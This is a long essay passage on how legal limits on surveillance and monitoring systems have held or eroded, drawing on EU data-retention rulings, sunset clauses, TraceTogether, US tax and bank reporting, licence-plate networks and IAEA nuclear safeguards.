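The Court of Justice of the EU can strike down legislation, so it can restrain lawmakers where the GDPR can't. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a 2006 directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications and locations for six months to two years. It did so because the directive interfered seriously with privacy without limiting the interference to what was strictly necessary, according to the Court's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014). The directive covered people with no connection to any crime and set no clear conditions for access to their records.

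Eight years later, the Court upheld a directive on airline passenger records but interpreted it narrowly. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) allows governments to collect the records of all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The directive had let authorities keep every passenger's data for five years. According to eucrim's *CJEU*, they must now generally delete it after six months unless they have found a link to terrorism or serious crime.

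In April 2024 the Court was more permissive in a case about Hadopi, a French agency that pursued illegal file sharing. Copyright holders gave Hadopi the internet addresses of suspected file sharers, and Hadopi asked internet providers for the names behind those addresses, without review by a judge. After sending two warnings, it could refer persistent offenders to prosecutors.

eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the conditions under which all 27 judges accepted most of this. Governments may require providers to keep everyone's internet addresses to fight crime in general, not only serious crime, if technology keeps those addresses in "watertight separation" from names, locations and other records. A public authority other than the one seeking access must regularly check the separation. If it holds, officials can usually link an address to a name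 without a judge's approval, because the link reveals little about the person's private life. At the third stage, when Hadopi considers a referral to prosecutors, a court or independent body must first review the case, and a human must take part in that review.

The ruling allows lighter legal control when a system's design is narrow. This gives governments a reason to build systems that separate data properly, but it also makes privacy depend more on the engineering. Someone who later linked the databases could build detailed profiles from records that companies already held on everyone. La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups that brought the case, said the Court had opened the way to mass surveillance of the internet. The German Bar Association objected that judicial approval had become the exception. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) described the judgment as significant for the new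 data-retention legislation it expected the European Commission to propose in 2026.

Across the three cases, the legal test loosened step by step, much as Volokh would predict for precedents. The Court has also kept asking governments to justify what they collect, which a purpose clause alone would not achieve.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to counter the advantage of existing systems by requiring supporters to win a new vote to keep them.

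Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI obtain court orders for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005, then postponed the date nine times. Five of those extensions lasted about three months or less.

In 2006 the surveillance court accepted the argument that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant to terrorism investigations, and the NSA began collecting them in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public and many of the legislators who later voted to renew Section 215 did not know this until Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

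The expiry date became useful after the leak. The power lapsed for a day in June 2015 before Congress renewed it without the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, when only the House had passed a renewal. The Senate passed an amended version that May, but President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never completed the bill. The FBI went back to a narrower power from before 2001, but it could still use the expired power for investigations that had begun before it expired.

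The clause did eventually end the power, but for years Congress had to vote on a power that many members didn't understand. A better clause would require the operator to publish, well before the vote, how it interprets the law and how many people the power has affected. It would also specify what happens to data and open investigations after the power expires. Surveillance under Section 702, for instance, could continue after the law that authorized it had expired.

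After the *Digital Rights Ireland* ruling, the British government feared that phone companies would start deleting records. Parliament passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act in four days in July 2014 and set it to expire at the end of 2016. The act also required an independent review of surveillance law.

The law expired, but Parliament replaced it with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which Britain later gave Apple its notice. The deadline gave Parliament time for the debate it had skipped in 2014, and the resulting act expanded both surveillance and oversight. For example, it let the government require companies to keep records for up to a year of the internet services each customer connected to, and it required judges to approve the most intrusive warrants. A sunset clause can force a decision, but it doesn't make a narrower law more likely than a broader one. Another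 example is the EU's temporary permission to scan messages, which was renewed twice.

### Promises that gave way

In March 2020, Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been near each other. The government said it would use the data only to trace people exposed to COVID-19. By January 2021, nearly 80% of residents were using the app or a matching token. A minister then told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and the government confirmed that the police had already done so in a murder case.

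The promise had never been written into law, and the police had a general legal power to demand data. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. When the government wound the system down in 2023, it said it had deleted the data except for records from the murder case.

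The statute worked better than the promise, although it also allowed part of the new use to continue for as long as the system ran. Australia had passed its law in May 2020, within weeks of launching a similar app, and made it a crime to use the data for ordinary police work. Legislating before people hand over their data is safer, because there is not yet any data that the legislature could let the police use.

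Legislatures can lift legal limits on the use of data in an emergency. Before the 1940 US census, President Franklin Roosevelt assured Americans that nobody would disclose information about any individual, and the law required confidentiality. In March 1942, three months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Congress let the Commerce Department share census data with other agencies for the war. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson showed in 2007.

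The greater harm came from statistics that named no one. The Census Bureau had already given the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, down to city blocks in some places. The army used them to plan the forced removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Confidentiality rules that protect only individuals would not have prevented this, nor would a modern exception for statistics that considered only whether someone could identify a person. A designer should ask what someone could learn about a group from the published totals, and whether the monitor needs to record traits such as ancestry at all.

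Congress let the wartime power end in 1947 and later restored strict confidentiality. But no ordinary statute can bind a future legislature, so a new law could remove the protection from any records that still exist.

### A ban that named the police

Germany began charging trucks to use its autobahns in 2005. The toll system records when and where trucks travel, and cameras photograph vehicles to catch drivers who don't pay. Before tolling began, parliament limited the data to the purposes of the toll law and prohibited anyone from transferring, using or seizing it under any other law.

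A prosecutor's power to seize evidence might have overridden a general clause limiting the data's purpose, as it overrode Singapore's promise, but the second rule in the German law left judges no competing interests to weigh. In late 2005 the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, called for police access in serious cases, but he did not get it. Parliament kept the ban when it replaced the toll law in 2011, and the ban was still in the statute a decade later.

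Between 2008 and 2013, a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German autobahns and seriously injured a woman. Because the ban kept federal police from using the toll data, they set up their own license-plate readers along the routes, which helped them identify him. Their chief then asked for access to the toll data. The ban protected one database but could not stop the state from collecting similar data another way. However, the police had to build the second system for a particular case, which took more effort than using a database that already covered the whole country.

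### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The confidentiality of US tax records has held in part. After Watergate exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies except under strict conditions, as Raymond (2026) recounts in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. One exception covers criminal cases unrelated to tax. The agency requesting the information must give the taxpayer's name and address, and only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive it.

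In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that, for most matches, IRS software compared names and taxpayer numbers but did not check the address ICE had supplied. The software accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if the rest of the field read "Unknown Address". The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, about 4% of those requested, all to one ICE employee.

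The judge who blocked further sharing in November 2025 later found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026). The IRS estimated that fewer than 5% of the disclosures, or at most about 2,400, involved an incomplete or insufficient address. The judge's figure is much higher because it includes every match for which the IRS had not checked whether ICE supplied an address.

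An appeals court upheld the block on September 8, 2026, and warned that officials who willfully disclose tax information face "steep civil and criminal consequences", as FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reported. But in February the same court had refused to block the agreement itself. It read the law as allowing the IRS to disclose addresses in response to proper requests, and declined to add a limit on their number.

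The purpose rule was weaker than it looked because immigration offenses can be crimes and the exception covers crimes in general. The conditions on each request did more to protect taxpayers. They make bulk requests difficult, since it is hard for an official to name an investigator and a valid address for each of a million people. These conditions failed at first because the IRS automated the process and skipped the checks. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration also found that the agreement did not meet data protection requirements, according to Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says*.

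The courts acted only after ICE had the addresses. A judge in Massachusetts ordered ICE in February 2026 not to view or use them, and the government appealed. At the October hearing, the appeals judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. To avoid relying on a late remedy, a designer could make the software reject any request that lacks a required detail and limit the number of requests it answers in a day without outside approval.

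### License-plate networks

Police in the United States generally introduced license-plate readers to find stolen cars, wanted suspects and missing people. They can do this by checking each plate against a list of plates they are looking for, but most departments also store the plates that don't match. Companies such as Flock Safety let departments search one another's records, so a camera that a town bought to find stolen cars can become part of a national record of where people drive.

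In 2025 the news site 404 Media used search logs to show that local police had run searches for immigration enforcement, although Flock had no contract with ICE. That May, a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 80,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

Illinois had banned the use of license plate data for immigration or abortion cases. That August, a state audit found that Flock had nevertheless given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock then paused its pilot programs with federal agencies. The law gave the state grounds to intervene and the logs provided evidence, but only after the searches had taken place. A department that shares data with thousands of others also has to trust the reasons they enter for their searches.

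New Hampshire relies on data minimization instead. Its law requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it produces a match that leads to an arrest, a citation or the identification of a missing person or wanted vehicle. Police can still find a stolen car as it passes, but they can't look up where a driver went last month, either for themselves or for another agency. This limit does not depend on how officials interpret the word "purpose", but it also prevents police from using old records to trace a killer's car after a murder.

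## How anti-money-laundering reporting grew

American banks have reported their customers' transactions to the government for more than half a century, long enough to test how well legal limits on monitoring last. The system began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Congress was concerned that Americans were using foreign accounts to evade the law and that banks kept inconsistent records, so it let the Treasury Department require records and reports.

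The act left the reporting threshold to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in 1972. Banks must file a currency transaction report, or cash report, when a customer deposits or withdraws more than that in cash in a day. The report gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer number.

This was a good rule for a narrow monitor in one respect, because a teller can apply it without guessing at anyone's intentions. But moving a lot of cash is legal, and restaurants and shops do it all the time, so the reports mostly concern innocent people even when banks make no mistakes.

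### Two Supreme Court rulings

Bankers, customers and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the act, and a lower court blocked the reports on domestic cash, ruling that they violated the Fourth Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974) and upheld the other reporting and record-keeping rules. Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, warned that extending the reports significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions.

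Inflation has since extended them without any new rule. In 2023, $10,000 bought about as much as $1,370 had bought in 1972.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), Treasury agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia obtained a suspect's records from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no legitimate expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips he had shared with a bank. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that gives customers notice of many federal requests for their records but exempts the reports that banks have to file. The courts had largely let Congress and the Treasury decide how far reporting should go.

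### From cash to suspicion

Congress made money laundering and "structuring" (splitting up a transaction to avoid a cash report) federal crimes in 1986. In 1992 it authorized a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report, which banks began filing in 1996. A bank must generally file one when it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. The bank may not tell the customer, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.

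The new reports depended on a bank's judgment of what a customer might be doing, a much looser standard than a cash threshold. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then required more kinds of business to verify their customers' identities and look for terrorist financing as well as laundering. Terrorist financing is even harder to recognize, because the money may come from a lawful job and the sums can be small.

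Other countries adopted similar systems through the Financial Action Task Force, which the leaders of seven large economies founded in 1989. The task force's first recommendations, in 1990, dealt with drug money, and it extended them to other serious crimes in 1996 and to terrorist financing in 2001. The task force can't pass laws, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat those countries as risky. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. By fiscal 2025, 182 national agencies that collect such reports belonged to a network for exchanging them, according to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that runs the US system.

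### Four ways the system widened

The laundering offense has grown to cover the proceeds of more than 200 other crimes, and banks report suspected violations of many kinds. FinCEN can also direct banks' attention to a new target by publishing an advisory with a key term to enter on the form. Such advisories often draw few reports. Of the 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, FinCEN counted only about 2,200 that responded to the seven advisories, alerts and notices it had issued that year.

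More kinds of business also had to report, including casinos and money services businesses, which cash checks and send money abroad. About 335,000 institutions and other filers now send reports to FinCEN. The form for cash reports has also grown. It has 57 fields, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), including some, such as gender, that FinCEN added when it moved to electronic filing. An estimated 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use the gender field, so it would fail the test of data minimization.

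The $10,000 threshold for cash reports never rose. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have reached about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports every year since 2014. Since 1987, banks have had to add up a customer's cash transactions over the day, including those at different branches. Some banks therefore record the identity of anyone who brings in $500, or any cash at all, in case the day's total passes $10,000.

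Finally, penalties encourage banks to file when in doubt. Suppose a report costs a bank $50 to prepare, and missing a launderer could bring a fine of $1 million. The bank saves money by filing whenever it sees more than a one-in-20,000 chance of that fine. The economist Előd Takáts made this argument in a 2007 paper on "crying wolf", which showed that very high fines can make reports less informative because banks bury the important ones among the rest. He suggested charging banks a fee for each report.

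FinCEN imposed $3.4 billion in penalties in fiscal 2024, nearly all on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly all on TD Bank. TD had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years, so the threat of a fine addresses a real problem. But the rules contain no comparable penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

The same incentive discourages banks from using the exemptions meant to reduce cash reports. Banks may exempt some established business customers, but large banks told GAO that they rarely do, because exempting a customer takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing.

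### How many reports, and who searches them

| Fiscal year | Cash reports | Suspicious activity reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20.6 million | 4.3 million |
| 2023 | 20.9 million | 4.6 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 4.7 million |
| 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |

Cash reports numbered 12.9 million in fiscal 2002. Suspicious activity reports have grown much faster, from about 81,000 in 1997, when only banks and similar institutions filed them. The ten largest filers now file nearly half of them.

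In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could search the reports with FinCEN's own tool, and more than 12,000 people had access the year before. Users do not need a warrant. Some federal agencies also download the reports into their own systems, where they ran 61.4 million of the 63.9 million searches in 2025. These agencies have to keep access logs, but FinCEN, which is responsible for the database, does not track how they use the downloaded data. When GAO tried to measure access in these systems, the FBI did not supply the report numbers needed to check for overlap with other agencies.

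Financial institutions filed 167 million cash reports from fiscal 2014 through 2023. Investigators opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal in those ten years. In 2023, they opened less than 3% through the portal and the agencies' own systems combined. These figures could be too high or too low, because a program may record a report as opened when it only appeared on a page, and an investigator may read a summary without opening the report.

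### What investigators get from the reports

Law enforcement agencies value the system. GAO estimated that 96% of the agencies with direct access had used cash reports in the previous three years and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) described an earlier survey, which found that more than 72% of investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies had used the wider set of bank reports between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new suspects or expanding a case.

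The FBI gives figures for the share of its active investigations linked to cash or suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025.

| FBI program | Linked to reports |
|---|---|
| Organized crime and drugs | 47.6% |
| Complex financial crime | 38.8% |
| Transnational crime and designated terrorist groups | 32.8% |
| Public corruption | 27.4% |
| International terrorism | 15.1% |

Terrorism has the lowest share, although it was the main reason for the expansion after 2001. The IRS's criminal investigators give a higher figure. In 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one report.

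An investigation can be linked to a report that did not help it. IRS investigators search the database in 94% of their cases, and nearly 11 million business customers appeared in cash reports in fiscal 2023, so a match on a business owner is unremarkable. A better measure is the share of cases that began with a report. At the IRS, that share was 11.7% in 2025, and about nine in ten of those cases began with a suspicious activity report. Only about 1% of new investigations began with a cash report.

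Still, the cash reports are useful in ways these counts don't measure. Criminals know about the $10,000 rule, and when they split their deposits to avoid it, banks notice and file a suspicious activity report. Investigators also can't tell in advance which report they will need. IRS officials told GAO that a cash report may identify the person who carried the money for a business, which bank records may not show.

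An estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead of cash reports, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently, which suggests the government could drop many cash reports with only modest harm to investigations. But raising the dollar threshold is a crude way to choose which ones. Investigators opened reports above $50,000 only slightly more often than those below it (3.4% versus 2.2%), and because small transactions are so common, more than half of the reports they opened were for $20,000 or less. A $20,000 threshold would cut filings by 65% but lose many of the reports investigators look at. Exempting routine deposits by established restaurants, grocers and gas stations might affect investigators less, since they open those reports less often than average.

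### What nobody has measured

The government can't say how many convictions the reports produce. A law passed in 2021 required the Justice Department to give the Treasury yearly statistics on how often the reports contribute to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department asked had supplied these statistics, mostly because their systems don't link reports to case outcomes. The department has since improved its data collection, but its second annual report still gave no outcomes for cash reports.

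Authorities seem to recover little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol put the share of criminal profits confiscated in the EU at about 1% in 2016. Both figures rest on rough guesses about how much criminals earn. They also leave out crimes that the system deterred, which nobody knows how to count.

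FinCEN has better evidence of success from a separate program that helps victims of online fraud. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million. Partner agencies froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million. But each case starts with a complaint about a particular theft, so the program's results are little help in judging the value of reporting millions of ordinary transactions.

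The costs are easier to estimate. FinCEN's figures imply that a cash report costs about $3.40 to file, while several banks and credit unions told GAO it costs them $10 to $81. At those rates, the 21.5 million cash reports from 2025 would have cost about $73 million to $1.7 billion.

Customers can lose their accounts because of money-laundering risk. A 2018 survey by Congress's audit office estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts for this reason. A customer whose bank has filed a suspicious activity report can't challenge it, because the bank isn't allowed to reveal that the report exists. People on the terrorist watchlist, by contrast, can file a complaint if they have trouble at an airport.

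Enforcement of the law against structuring has also hurt people whose money was legal. In 2013 the IRS seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa, because she had made deposits of less than $10,000. The government later dropped the case. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of such seizures and found that the money was legal in about nine cases out of ten. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019.

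### The rollback of 2025 and 2026

The government has recently dropped some of this reporting, and the biggest change concerns company ownership. Criminals can hide money in companies that don't disclose who owns them, so in 2021 Congress required most small companies to name the people who own or control them. The rule, which took effect in 2024, covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz. After a series of lawsuits, the Treasury exempted all US companies in March 2025, so the rule now covers only about 20,000 foreign companies.

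The exemption became permanent in August 2026. The Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) also announced that FinCEN would delete the information it already held about Americans. Governments rarely delete a database they have just built, and deletion protects people better than a promise not to look. But banks had hoped to use the database to check their customers (Sanneh, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, 2026). They still have to ask business customers about ownership themselves, though in November FinCEN proposed adding an existing exemption from repeated checks to its rules (EconoTimes, *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules*, 2026).

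In November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve also withdrew a 2020 proposal to lower the recordkeeping threshold for international transfers from $3,000 to $250. Banks must keep records of transfers at or above the threshold and pass the details along with the money. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies cited the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and law. Some of the nearly 3,000 comments had warned that the lower threshold would burden small institutions and push people who send money home toward less supervised services. The proposal had never taken effect, so withdrawing it left existing monitoring unchanged.

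Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September that the department might also raise the old thresholds for cash and suspicious activity reports, and might consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

### New demands at the same time

While the Treasury was reducing reporting requirements for companies, it asked for more information about other people. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. A federal court temporarily blocked the order, and FinCEN replaced it that September with one that had a $1,000 threshold, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). The current version covers parts of eight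 counties in Texas and New Mexico and runs until March 2027, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026). The Treasury says the orders help it fight drug cartels.

In June 2026 FinCEN (2026) asked banks to report signs that employers were hiring immigrants without permission to work. The advisory concentrates on identity theft and payroll tax fraud, which are crimes regardless of who commits them. But new guidance also lets banks share information about customers based on signs such as an individual taxpayer number, according to Baltimore Star's *US widens bank reporting rules tied to immigration efforts*. Many people who use these numbers are obeying the law, because the IRS issues them so that people without a Social Security number can pay taxes. Bessent said the advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration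 officers". But ICE is one of the heaviest users of the reports and keeps a copy of them in its own system.

Banks had lobbied for months against a stricter plan that would have made them collect every customer's citizenship status. *Treasury warns banks of 'red flags'* (Hussein and Sweet, 2026) reports that the banks objected to the expense and paperwork, and that the president's order in May offered guidance instead.

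These decisions suggest that the cost to businesses drove the rollback more than concern for privacy did. Bessent described the end of ownership reporting as a cut in red tape, and raising the thresholds would mainly help small banks. Unlike companies and banks, most people who cash checks near the border have no lawyers or trade associations to press their case, although the lawsuit over the $200 order did win them some relief. The administration probably would not have issued that order if its main concern had been customers' privacy.

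The EU is mostly moving the other way. A regulation it adopted in 2024, due to apply from July 2027, bans cash payments above €10,000 in business and extends anti-money-laundering duties to more cryptocurrency companies, dealers in luxury goods and, later, professional football clubs. A new authority in Frankfurt will directly supervise some of the riskiest financial institutions. The EU is also keeping its registers of company owners, but its highest court ruled in 2022 that opening them to the public violated the owners' privacy. The new rules therefore limit access to authorities, businesses that must check their customers, and people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating financial crime.

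### A narrower search within the same system

Anti-money-laundering reporting was broad from the start, since it collected records of lawful transactions. Its growth is therefore weak evidence that a monitor with a precise target, such as a list of pathogen sequences, would grow similarly. The cash threshold is more worrying for designers because it was a clear, objective limit that came to cover far more people even though its dollar amount stayed the same for over 50 years. A designer who sets a limit in money, or in anything else whose meaning changes over time, should make it adjust automatically and require the operator to justify keeping reports that nobody opens.

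The US system also includes a much narrower kind of search. Under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators who reasonably suspect someone of money laundering or terrorism can send the name to financial institutions through FinCEN. The institutions search their own records and report only matches. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and organizations, and received 64,259 positive responses. By comparison, banks and other businesses filed more than 26 million cash and suspicious activity reports that year.

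These searches can't find criminals whom nobody suspects yet, and only about a quarter of agencies told GAO that they could work as efficiently if the searches replaced cash reports. The searches also reveal suspects' names to thousands of institutions, any of which might treat an innocent customer as a risk. Private set intersection could prevent this disclosure by letting a bank compare its customers with the government's list without learning who is on it.

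## How nuclear safeguards moved from counting material to wider access

Nuclear safeguards are inspections that check whether countries are turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Like financial reporting, they have expanded, but the governments under inspection negotiated the main expansion themselves, while financial reporting came to cover far more people without their consent. The IAEA, which runs the inspections, at first worked under strict written limits on what its inspectors could see. Those limits protected industrial secrets but also helped Iraq hide a weapons program.

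### The bargain of 1972

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of their civilian nuclear programs and promise not to acquire weapons. In 1967, while governments were negotiating the treaty, Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons objected to inspections that nuclear-armed countries would not have to accept, according to the US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. They had growing nuclear industries and did not want inspectors to slow their plants or learn secrets that could help foreign competitors.

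The model agreement that followed, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), is usually called INFCIRC/153, after its document number. It limits inspections in several ways:

- Their "exclusive purpose" is to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.
- The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must be willing to read sensitive designs on the country's premises instead of taking copies.
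- On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to "strategic points", places agreed in advance where they can measure or watch the material, and may read the accounting records.
- The agreement allows about 50 days of an inspector's time per year for each reactor. Inspectors normally give between a day and a week of notice, and the country can reject individual inspectors.

The agreement does not cover mines. It also lets a country withdraw material from inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel.

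The agency's formal mandate was broader than these rules suggest. It covered all the material in a country's peaceful nuclear activities, declared or not, and the agency could ask for a "special inspection" of other places if it found the country's information inadequate. In practice, inspectors spent their time checking what governments had declared.

### Counting plutonium

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material a country would need to make one bomb, allowing for waste. It also sets deadlines for noticing the loss, called timeliness goals. The physicist Edwin Lyman gives the main figures in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005).

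| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg, or about two fuel assemblies | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Critics consider the amounts too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kilogram.

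Inspectors look for losses much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 7,200 and ships out 7,150. It should have 550 left. If the inspectors find 542, the 8-kilogram difference is called "material unaccounted for".

At a plant of this size, measurement error would hide the loss of 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity. If the error is typically 1%, the uncertainty on 7,200 kilograms is 72 kilograms, or nine significant quantities. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 × 72, or about 118 kilograms. A diversion of 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. A diversion would have to reach about 237 kilograms, twice that threshold, before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing it. Marvin Miller of MIT did a similar calculation for Japan's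 Rokkasho plant in 1990 and got 246 kilograms.

Taking inventory every month would reduce the error for each period to about 6 kilograms, because less plutonium would pass through between checks. But it would interrupt production, and a thief could still take a little each month.

Lyman describes several discrepancies in plutonium accounting. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator blamed powder stuck inside the equipment. Cleaning out and replacing the equipment to bring the figure below 10 kilograms took until 1996 and cost $100 million. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The accounting staff then spotted the problem before the safety instruments did. There is no evidence of theft in either case, but the same discrepancies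 could have concealed one for months or years.

Seals and cameras make up for some of this weakness. Inspectors can seal a container of plutonium after measuring it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't need to measure it again. A camera can show whether anyone moved a container or opened a door. The IAEA calls the result "continuity of knowledge". If a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure everything again. Seals and cameras also provide no information about buildings where the agency hasn't installed them.

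### Iraq and North Korea

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center to check its declared reactor fuel, and found it all there. Other buildings at the site housed part of a secret weapons program, but they were not on the list of strategic points. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq. They found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly at sites the IAEA had never visited. Iraq had also begun a crash plan to use its declared fuel in a bomb, but the war interrupted it.

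The accounting had been accurate but covered the wrong material. Any monitor that checks only what people declare has this weakness, because a cheat can declare one activity honestly and carry out another elsewhere.

North Korea, by contrast, made a false declaration that inspectors could test. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory with cloth and sent the swabs for analysis. Plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, that decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several operations in different years, which meant that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

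American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste sites. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of them, and North Korea refused. The next month it announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended that decision. It withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The sampling had worked well, but it gave inspectors no way to enter a site without the government's consent.

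### What the Additional Protocol changed

After Iraq, the IAEA divided its proposed reforms into those it could carry out under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. It began carrying out the first group in 1995. Governments negotiated a new text for the second group in an IAEA committee in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) covers these negotiations. The agency's board approved the result, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), in May 1997. An IAEA booklet describes the aim as credible assurance about "the absence of undeclared material and activities" as well as about declared material.

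| | 1972 agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What a country declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, relevant research without nuclear material, makers of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors may go | Strategic points, or elsewhere by special inspection | Also any place on a nuclear site, other declared locations, and places elsewhere to take samples |
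| Usual notice | A day to a week | A day, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting |
| Main evidence | Measurements and records | Also swabs, soil and water samples, and comparison of many sources |

The protocol calls the new visits "complementary access". Their main tool, environmental sampling, is fairly narrow, because a swab can detect a speck of enriched uranium without exposing a site's documents. Sampling can still reveal sensitive facts, such as how highly a plant enriches its uranium.

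As in chemical weapons inspections, countries can use managed access to protect commercial information or details that would help someone build a weapon. The U.S. Code also bars inspections under the protocol from extending to financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the protocol requires it.

The protocol also limits the agency's discretion. Inspectors may not check the new declarations mechanically or systematically, so they need a reason to visit most places outside nuclear sites. If they have a question about a declaration, they normally have to let the country answer it first. Sampling across a wide area requires further approval from the board.

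Even these powers cannot guarantee that inspectors will find a hidden plant. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded this. Lyman also worried that the agency would neglect material accounting as it pursued wider access. His concern seems reasonable, since a country that already has tons of declared plutonium might find it easier to divert some than to build a secret reactor.
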